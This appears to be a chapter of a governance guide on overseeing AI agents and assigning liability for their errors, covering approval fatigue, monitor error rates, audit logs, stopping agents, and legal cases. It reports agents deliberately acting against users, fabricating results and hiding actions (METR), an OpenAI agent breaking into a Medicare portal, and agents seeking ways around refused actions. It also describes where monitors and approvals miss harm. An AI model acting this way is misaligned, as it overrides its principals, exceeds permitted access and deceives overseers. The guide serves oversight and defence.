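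People do have one advantage over an automatic checker: they know what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The person who made the request could have said in a few seconds whether they had agreed to that.

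### Seventeen hours of requests a day

Suppose the wholesaler runs 50 agents, and each makes 40 requests a day. Reviewing all 2,000 requests at 30 seconds each takes 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, more than two full-time jobs. The agents also have to wait for answers, so a request made at 5 p.m. may hold up a task until the next morning.

The best available data on how people handle frequent approval requests come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests; an earlier post gave 93 percent. Most of these requests probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do sometimes object when they can judge a whole plan. But they may reject a plan because a different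 design would be better rather than because the plan is dangerous.

Anthropic also tested users' attention. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They rejected it about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests.

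The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers rejected only six of those 116, so requiring both the checker and a tester to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The experiment can't show how well an accountant would review payments. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. Its post gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a checker could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking all commands.

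Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

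Experience changes how people supervise agents. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, which contains notes on another Anthropic study, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to move from approving every step to watching and intervening. That may suit a programmer watching one agent but not a clerk with 50 agents running in the background.

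These data don't show whether the experienced users' work was safer. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) repeats Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who distrust an agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

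### Asking less often

If only 5 percent of the wholesaler's 2,000 requests need approval, the review takes 50 minutes. The benefit depends on choosing the right 100 requests. Suppose rules on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders select 90 percent of harmful requests, and a rested reviewer recognises 70 percent of those. The firm then stops 63 percent of harmful requests. If a tired reviewer instead checks all 2,000 and performs like Anthropic's testers, the firm stops about 14 percent. The 90 and 70 percent figures are invented, but the rules could select far fewer harmful requests and the firm would still stop more than it would by reviewing everything.

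Even 100 requests may be too many for one sitting, since the testers' attention fell sharply after 50. The wholesaler could divide them between two people or between morning and afternoon.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A firm that wants people to approve a few dangerous actions should therefore avoid asking them about harmless ones.

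The vendor may also change the approval process. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, although users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Administrators can set the mode for the whole organisation, and should do so if the firm relies on manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

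### Refusing and undoing

An approver may be reluctant to use their formal right to refuse. If a wholesaler judges its clerks by how many disputes they close, every refusal counts against them. A request may also come too late. If an agent promises a supplier a credit by email and only then asks for approval to issue it, refusing means breaking that promise.

The firm can remove much of this difficulty by requiring approval before the first step it can't reverse, which in this case is sending the email. It can also treat an unanswered request as refused and stop measuring reviewers by speed. For actions that are easy to reverse, such as a correction in the firm's own ledger, checking a sample afterwards may be enough.

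Refusing one action doesn't end the task, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction not to work around it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. A firm could set a similar limit for actions refused by human reviewers, since an agent that keeps proposing variations of a refused payment will eventually reach a hurried reviewer, who may approve one.

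A human reviewer can therefore control an agent when they receive only a few well-chosen approval requests, know the subject and can refuse. Requiring approval for every action does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

### When to give an agent more freedom

Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* describes an Amazon Web Services (AWS) report based on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. AWS advises firms to require human approval at first, give an agent more autonomy only after it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing it again. It compares this to a new employee's probation. The advice is sensible, but AWS sells computing services for agents, and interviews can't show whether firms that follow the advice have fewer accidents.

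The right length for the probation depends on the error rate the firm can accept. Suppose the wholesaler's staff review all 300 disputes in a month and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the 300th power), so the wholesaler can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, staff would need to review about 3,000 disputes without finding a serious error, which would take ten months.

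This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 13.6 percent, as in Anthropic's experiment, an agent with a 1 percent error rate would appear error-free in about two months out of three. The firm should test its reviewers with planted errors before it treats their approvals as evidence about the agent's error rate.

The wholesaler could raise the credit limit from €100 to €250 and then to €500, with a month of full review at each level. It should decide beforehand what would lower the limit again, such as one wrong payment or a new model from the vendor. Those reviews tested the old model, so their results may not apply to the new one.

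### What a useful log contains

The wholesaler needs more than the final ledger entry to investigate a wrong credit. The table shows what an audit log of the €400 credit could contain.

| Part of the log | Entry for the credit | What the firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal of settling price differences, the €500 limit and the date of the current settings | Whether the task was within the agent's authority |
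| Data read | The invoice, order, delivery note and original contract, plus the search terms and the list of results | Whether the search missed the amendment |
| Tool calls | A credit of €400 to supplier 4417 and an email, with times | What the agent requested |
| Results | The credit's number in the ledger and the mail server's reply | What the other systems did |
| Identity | The dispute agent, its model version and the department it acted for | Which agent to stop and whom to ask |
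| Approver | Nobody, because the amount was below the limit | Whether a person reviewed the action |

The log should include the search terms, which are easy to forget, because without them the wholesaler couldn't repeat the search and find out why it had missed the amendment. When a person approves an action, the log should also record what the screen showed and how long the decision took. If an employee approved 200 payments at two seconds each, the firm can tell that the payments were barely checked.

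An agent's own account of its reasons cannot replace these records. A May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Some of the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's statements with the records of the systems it used. For example, if the agent claims that it checked the contract folder, the folder's access log should contain a matching entry.

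The firm should store these records where the agent can't change them. It should also limit who may read them, because a log of everything an agent has read can become a large collection of contracts, salaries and customer data.

### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read every log entry, so firms use software to flag suspicious actions. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. Software that detects 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would produce nine true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 8 percent of the alerts would be true, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

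Anthropic measured the error rates of an early version of its automatic checker. A fast filter looked at every action, and a slower second stage examined only those the filter flagged. Anthropic counted false alarms among 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and missed detections among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 actions, with ten harmful ones.

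| System | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

At five minutes per alert, a person would need about 71 hours to review the alerts from the fast filter alone and four hours to review those that remain after both stages. Using both stages saves about 67 hours but misses one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions are small ledger errors, but not if one of them could delete the customer database.

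The miss rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. The two stages together missed 17 percent of the 52 cases, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

A firm can reduce reviewers' work by combining related alerts. If one faulty price list causes 50 wrong credits, the reviewer needs only one alert with 50 entries. Ranking alerts by possible damage also helps. Anthropic used a scale on which 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. An alert that might be a 10 deserves attention before one that is almost certainly a 1.

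### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public statistics and internal files. The agent, which had been assigned to research medical spending, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

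Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs the portal.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
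| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email in its daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the access when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It had kept a record of the agent's actions for almost eight weeks before anyone recognised what was in it. An alert at the time could have shortened this delay, but a more detailed log would not have.

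OpenAI waited another 29 days before sending the email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information. A short first message listing what was still unknown would have let Services Australia start its own investigation in August.

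The agency had not noticed the access on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Firms can't assume that those harmed by an agent's mistake will notice it and complain.

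Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It has since started monitoring models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another case within 48 hours. One quick warning is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases the monitoring misses.

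The incident involved a developer's experimental agent, so it can't show how often agents in ordinary firms enter other organisations' systems. But the email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours, which gives firms a reason to have someone monitor the address where outsiders report problems. The incident is also a reason to agree in advance who will contact an affected customer or supplier.

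In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that AI companies will have to disclose AI incidents immediately. But under the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline.

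### Watching many agents at once

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would need more than 583 hours to look at them all.

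The investigators used AI to help with the analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning had often swayed the AI analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This fits Anthropic's finding that its checker worked better without the agent's explanations. A firm that uses one model to review another's work should start with the other model's actions and treat its stated reasons as claims to test.

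Groups of agents can also cause damage that nobody would notice by checking them one at a time. If ten of the wholesaler's agents each issue a €400 credit to the same supplier, each stays within its own limit and daily cap, but the credits total €4,000. An alert on each supplier's total would catch this. The firm should also let agents exchange messages only where the work requires it, since 50 agents form 1,225 possible pairs.

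When one agent delegates part of its task to another, the second agent may treat the instruction as if it came from a person. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks a task before an agent passes it on, while the software can still compare it with the user's original request. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, because a prompt injection may have misled that agent. A firm can do something similar by attaching the original human instruction to every task passed between agents.

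### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Stopping an agent, withdrawing its credentials and restoring its data are separate abilities, and a firm may have one without the others. Cyber Daily reports advice from government cyber agencies that similarly puts access management in one recommendation and containment and recovery in another.

| Ability | What it achieves | What may remain | How to test it |
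|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | It begins no new steps | Requests it has already sent, scheduled emails, other agents it started | Stop it in the middle of a test task and see what still happens |
| Withdrawing credentials | Other systems refuse its requests | Open sessions, and any other credential it has obtained | Send a request with the old credential |
| Restoring data | Records return to an earlier state | Emails, payments and copies outside the firm | Restore a backup to a test system and compare the records |

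Suppose an agent starts entering wrong payment terms in the wholesaler's supplier records at 10 a.m., and a clerk notices at 11:30. By then the agent has changed 60 records, and employees have made 45 correct changes. Restoring the whole database to its 10 a.m. state would also erase the employees' work, but if the log identifies the agent's changes, the wholesaler can reverse just those 60. It still has to check separately any payments made under the wrong terms.

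The wholesaler should stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and save the logs before it repairs the records. If it restores the data first, the agent may repeat its changes. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems, for example when it has issued a credit but not yet informed the supplier, so somebody has to check for unfinished work.

The clerk should be allowed to stop the agent without waiting for a manager. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs €200 in delayed work, while a faulty agent would do €4,000 of damage before the manager answers. Stopping it is then worthwhile whenever the clerk thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that something is wrong. If the firm criticises employees for false alarms, they will learn to wait until they are much more certain than that.

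Managers may think their firm is better prepared than it is. The Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners whether their organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections. Among senior executives, 65 percent said yes, compared with 35 percent of staff and technicians, according to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*. The executives may know of plans that the technicians don't, but technicians can't use a plan they have never heard of when an incident occurs. OpenText, which sells security software, sponsored the survey.

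A drill is a better test than a survey. The wholesaler could plant a harmless fault in a copy of its accounting system and time how long its staff take to notice it, stop the agent, disable the credential and restore the records. Doing well at one of these steps doesn't guarantee doing well at the others. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that, well before the Medicare incident, auditors had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" but judged the agency poorly placed to keep operating or recover after a major one.

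## Who answers for errors and harm

After a firm has stopped an agent and repaired its records, somebody still has to bear the loss. "Who is responsible" can mean four things: who inside the firm owns the system, who must pay under a contract, who is legally liable, and whom a supervisor holds responsible. A supervisor here is a public authority that oversees an industry, such as a bank regulator. The answers can differ. For example, a head of accounts can own a system without owing customers anything, and a bank can satisfy its supervisor and still lose a lawsuit.

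### One refund to the wrong customer

Suppose the wholesaler owes a shop called Lindner €1,800 for returned goods. An AI system confuses the shop with another customer, Lindner & Sons. The money goes to Lindner & Sons, which files for bankruptcy a week later.

With a chat tool, the clerk pastes in the return slip and a customer list, asks which account to pay, and copies the tool's wrong answer into the banking software. With an assistant in the accounting software, the clerk accepts the account it suggests. An agent finds the account and makes the payment itself.

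| Question | Chat tool | Embedded feature | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system inside the firm? | The manager named for the approved tool; nobody, if the clerk used a personal account | The head of accounts, though an administrator holds the switch | The manager who set its goal and limits |
| Who has to pay under contract? | The wholesaler, which still owes the shop €1,800 | Same | Same |
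| Who is liable in law if the late payment harms the shop? | Usually the wholesaler | Same | Same |
| Whom does a supervisor hold responsible? | Nobody, because wholesalers have no such supervisor; a bank would answer for its own use | Same | Same |

The shop's position is the same in all three versions. Its contract is with the wholesaler, and a payment to someone else doesn't settle the debt. The wholesaler can demand its money back from Lindner & Sons, but will probably have to wait with the other creditors.

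The pattern matters more when the wholesaler looks for someone to share the loss. With the chat tool, the developer will point out that an employee copied the number without checking it. The wholesaler may not recover much from the clerk either, since many European countries limit what employees must pay for ordinary mistakes at work. With the embedded feature, the vendor's software proposed the account, but the log records that the clerk accepted it. With the agent, no employee handled the payment. The wholesaler has a good claim if the software ignored a limit the vendor had promised to enforce, and a weak one if the model picked the wrong name within its limits. In each case, the wholesaler needs the records to prove what happened.

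### Who owns the system inside the firm

COSO advises firms to name an owner with authority over the tool. This is hardest for embedded features, because the person who understands refunds can rarely change the settings. The wholesaler could make the head of accounts the owner and require the administrator to turn the feature off within an hour if the head of accounts asks. Both need deputies, or the arrangement will fail when either is on leave.

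The owner should be someone other than the person who gave the final approval. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so a firm that blames the approver will often punish someone for a predictable lapse without fixing its cause. A clerk can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but the owner should answer for what the approval screen shows and how many requests each clerk receives.

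A firm's internal rules about who is responsible for AI errors don't limit what outsiders can claim from the firm. If the wholesaler's policy makes "the user" responsible for all AI output, the shop can still demand its €1,800 from the wholesaler.

### What contracts and insurance pay for

Standard terms for business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to the past twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits. Terms for generative AI usually add that outputs may be wrong and that the customer must check them. Suppose the wholesaler pays €6,000 a year for software that handles refunds, and a faulty update sends 40 refunds of €400 each to the wrong customers. The wholesaler recovers half and loses €8,000. Under such a cap, it could get at most €6,000 from the vendor. It would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult if the vendor never promised correct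 answers.

Vendors offer more protection against copyright claims. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, typically when a third party makes a claim. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they left its filters on, and OpenAI made a similar promise for some of its business products two months later. Neither promise covers payments to the wrong customer. The difference makes commercial sense, because a developer can reduce the copyright risk for all its customers through its training data and filters, but it can't know which customer a firm meant to pay. A contract with an AI indemnity may therefore cover none of the errors a small firm is most likely to make.

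Insurance may not cover these losses. Cyber policies mostly concern intrusions and lost data, crime policies concern theft and fraud, and professional indemnity policies concern clients' claims over faulty services. If a firm's own software sends a payment to the wrong account, with no intruder or thief involved, the loss can fall outside all three. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from these policies. Some specialist policies pay if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, but the firm has to measure that accuracy before it buys the policy.

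Even a policy that covers mistaken payments can leave the firm with most of the loss. Suppose the wholesaler's policy has a deductible of €5,000 per event. The insurer pays €3,000 of the €8,000 if it treats the faulty update as one event, but nothing if it treats each refund as a separate event. The wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether repeated errors with one cause count as one event, and whether an agent's action within its permissions counts as authorised.

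### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A firm can also owe money because of what its AI system wrote. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within days and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund.

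The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements it requires: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

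Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal's figures for fares and taxes add up to damages of C$670.88, but it made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour.

Lawyers largely agree on the result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) but give it different weight. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024) wrote to fellow legal scholars that it was low-level and analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases.

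The facts of the case further limit how widely the decision applies. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nothing in the decision shows that it used generative AI. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff without submitting them, and the tribunal rejected that defence for lack of evidence. Another firm that submitted its terms might win. The claim also requires carelessness, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care even though one answer was wrong.

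If the wholesaler's chatbot told a shop that it could return goods within 60 days, when their signed contract allows 30, the shop would have a weaker case than Moffatt did, because a business with a contract has more reason to doubt a chatbot than a grieving traveller does. But the wholesaler could hardly argue that the chatbot, rather than the firm, had made the statement.

### Mobley v. Workday

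*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

US federal laws against workplace discrimination apply to employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal trial court in California, allowed part of the case to continue on this basis. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found that Workday could plausibly be an agent, since employers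 had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. As she read the allegations, the software took part in the decision and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

Control is the difficult part of this theory. In common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and both must agree to this. Employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if rarely used. An employer can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections.

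Under this answer, a vendor that withholds the off switch and the logs could argue that it is less of an agent, because its customers have less control over it. Chang's list would still leave the employer the right to end the contract. But it would be odd if a vendor could reduce its liability by giving customers fewer ways to correct its mistakes.

Chang distinguishes vendors whose software influences the decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database without scores. By that test, an embedded feature that ranks applicants is similar to Workday's product, and an agent that sends rejections is at least as similar. The developer of a general chat tool is less like Workday because it probably never agreed to select the firm's staff, even if a manager pastes in 80 applications and asks for the best ten.

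The case is still unresolved. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide group action, which applicants aged 40 or older can choose to join. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but this is not the number of potential members, because one person can file many applications. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that a separate request for class certification was still pending after that approval.

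In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Workday also argued that an earlier California ruling to the contrary relied on deference to a government agency's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in June 2024. The trial court replied that the ruling did not depend on such deference. In March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial.

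None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. The 2024 decision tested whether Mobley's allegations would be enough if they were true, and the 2025 decision let other applicants receive notice and join. A trial court's rulings also don't bind other courts. The federal equal employment agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agent theory still holds because it rests on the statute's wording and on common law. This is convincing for private lawsuits, but Chang is defending the theory, and an appeals court might not accept it.

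The case gives employers little reassurance. Mobley didn't sue them, so the rulings don't decide their liability, and the same laws apply to employers first. If Mobley wins, applicants will be able to sue another company as well as the employer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, and deployers, the firms that use it. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants but not the refund to Lindner.

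A firm that uses a high-risk system has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
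- tell employees before it uses such a system on them, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

As Wang notes, the firm may organise its own staff and resources as it likes to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. If the provider's instructions are poor, its customers will find it harder to comply.

The EU has postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

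A deployer can become a provider in three ways: by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying such a system, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third matters most for chat tools and agents. If the wholesaler builds a permanent screening tool on a general-purpose model, it has probably become a provider. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes in 80 applications on one afternoon has changed the tool's purpose. A firm that buys a ranking feature from a personnel software vendor and uses it as intended remains a deployer. A small firm may therefore have fewer legal duties when it uses the more specialised product than when it uses a general chat tool.

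A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. However, the Act doesn't set out who must compensate a rejected applicant, who would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, cover defective software. But they compensate only individuals, for injuries, damaged private property and lost private data, so they wouldn't help the wholesaler recover its €1,800.

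### Two approaches to supervising banks

Banks have to explain their systems to a supervisor even when no customer complains. The United States and Singapore both updated their guidance in 2026 but made opposite choices about generative AI.

In April, three American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses one. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, states that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

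As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a decision. If a bank's statistical model calculates a credit score and an agent uses the score to turn the customer down, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. The bank must still comply with lending and consumer law. Including agents would have put little formal pressure on the bank, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and the regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators announced that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but such a request collects opinions and creates no duties.

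MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, specifies that this includes generative AI and agents. The expectations on oversight, inventories and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027. Those on staff skills, technology and controls throughout a system's life follow by 7 October 2028.

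An institution remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company developed or runs it. If the institution can't reduce the risk from a vendor's system to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the system. The draft was more specific about testing. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* says the draft proposed that institutions test third-party AI with their own data and test further when the vendor discloses too little.

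The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that, under the guidelines, the inventory should also name the people accountable for each use, and the board and senior management have to review policies and risks regularly. Institutions can use their existing committees. Basic rules, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for low-risk work like proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. This is sensible because a bank that had to assess every email draft would have less time for credit decisions.

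Singapore's guidelines are not law either. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the draft recommendations as non-binding but predicts that MAS will look at AI governance more often in its inspections. A bank's risk officer in Singapore can therefore tell the board what the supervisor will probably ask about an agent, while one in the United States has to argue from general duties. The advantage of the American approach is that it doesn't fix expectations for agents before anyone knows which ones work. MAS has also left some of these expectations open, since it plans to consult on additional guidance for agents in 2027.

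If an AI agent at a bank in Singapore sent a refund to the wrong customer, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) would ask the bank to explain the error, even if a vendor had built the agent. MAS's guidelines don't determine whether the bank can recover the money from the vendor.

### Should the deploying firm answer first?

There are good reasons to make the deploying firm, here the wholesaler, answer first. It chose to let software handle refunds, and it saves the clerk's time. It also knows that it has two customers called Lindner, which neither the software vendor nor the model developer could know. The shop has a contract with only one company and shouldn't have to find out which of the three caused the error. Wang warns that giving developers the final say would create "authority without consequence". In Wang's reading, public frameworks in the United States, Singapore and Japan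 tend to place responsibility on the deploying firm, while the EU places more of it on providers. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, so they are a better guide to what governments recommend than to what courts will decide.

The argument is weaker when the firm could not have prevented the fault. Copilot summarised customers' confidential emails even though those customers had set their policies correctly. A small firm also can't refuse a new model or see how the vendor tested it. If responsibility depends on choice, a firm that never chose the new model can reasonably object to being held responsible for its faults.

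Each customer's loss can be too small to pursue. Suppose a vendor's faulty update costs each of 5,000 customers €300, or €1.5 million in total, and the vendor could have avoided it with €200,000 of additional testing. The testing would have been well worth the money, but no customer will sue over €300. If each customer bears its own loss, the vendor saves €200,000 and risks only its reputation.

Under shared liability, the deploying firm would compensate the outsider and then recover part of the cost from the vendor, according to what each could have prevented. Vendors would raise their prices, but in the example, testing by the vendor adds €40 per customer and avoids a loss of €300. Firms might also check less if somebody else paid for their mistakes, which is a reason to leave part of the loss with the firm, and all of it when the firm's own data or settings caused the harm.

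Proof is a more serious problem, because the vendor often holds the only record of which model ran. A firm that has to prove the vendor was at fault using the vendor's own logs will often fail. The law could presume that an update caused the errors if they began on the day of the update and the vendor can't produce its records. Some vendors would then pay for errors they didn't cause, but they could protect themselves by keeping better logs, which their customers need anyway. Small vendors might struggle with the cost. Capping their liability in proportion to their revenue would help, but their customers would have to absorb more of the losses.

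For now, it seems best for the deploying firm to pay the harmed outsider first, then recover the cost of faulty updates from the vendor under a clause in their contract. The wholesaler is more likely to get such a clause from a small supplier than from Microsoft, as with longer notice of model changes.

Responsibility is harder to share when a firm's agent deals directly with another company's systems. In The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, asks who is responsible if a customer's agent makes a wrong transaction or exceeds its instructions. The bank can't tell whether the agent is acting within its mandate. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would show the bank whom an agent represents and what it may do. The bank could then refuse a payment outside the agent's authority. It would still send the €1,800 to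 Lindner & Sons, because the wholesaler had authorised its agent to pay refunds.
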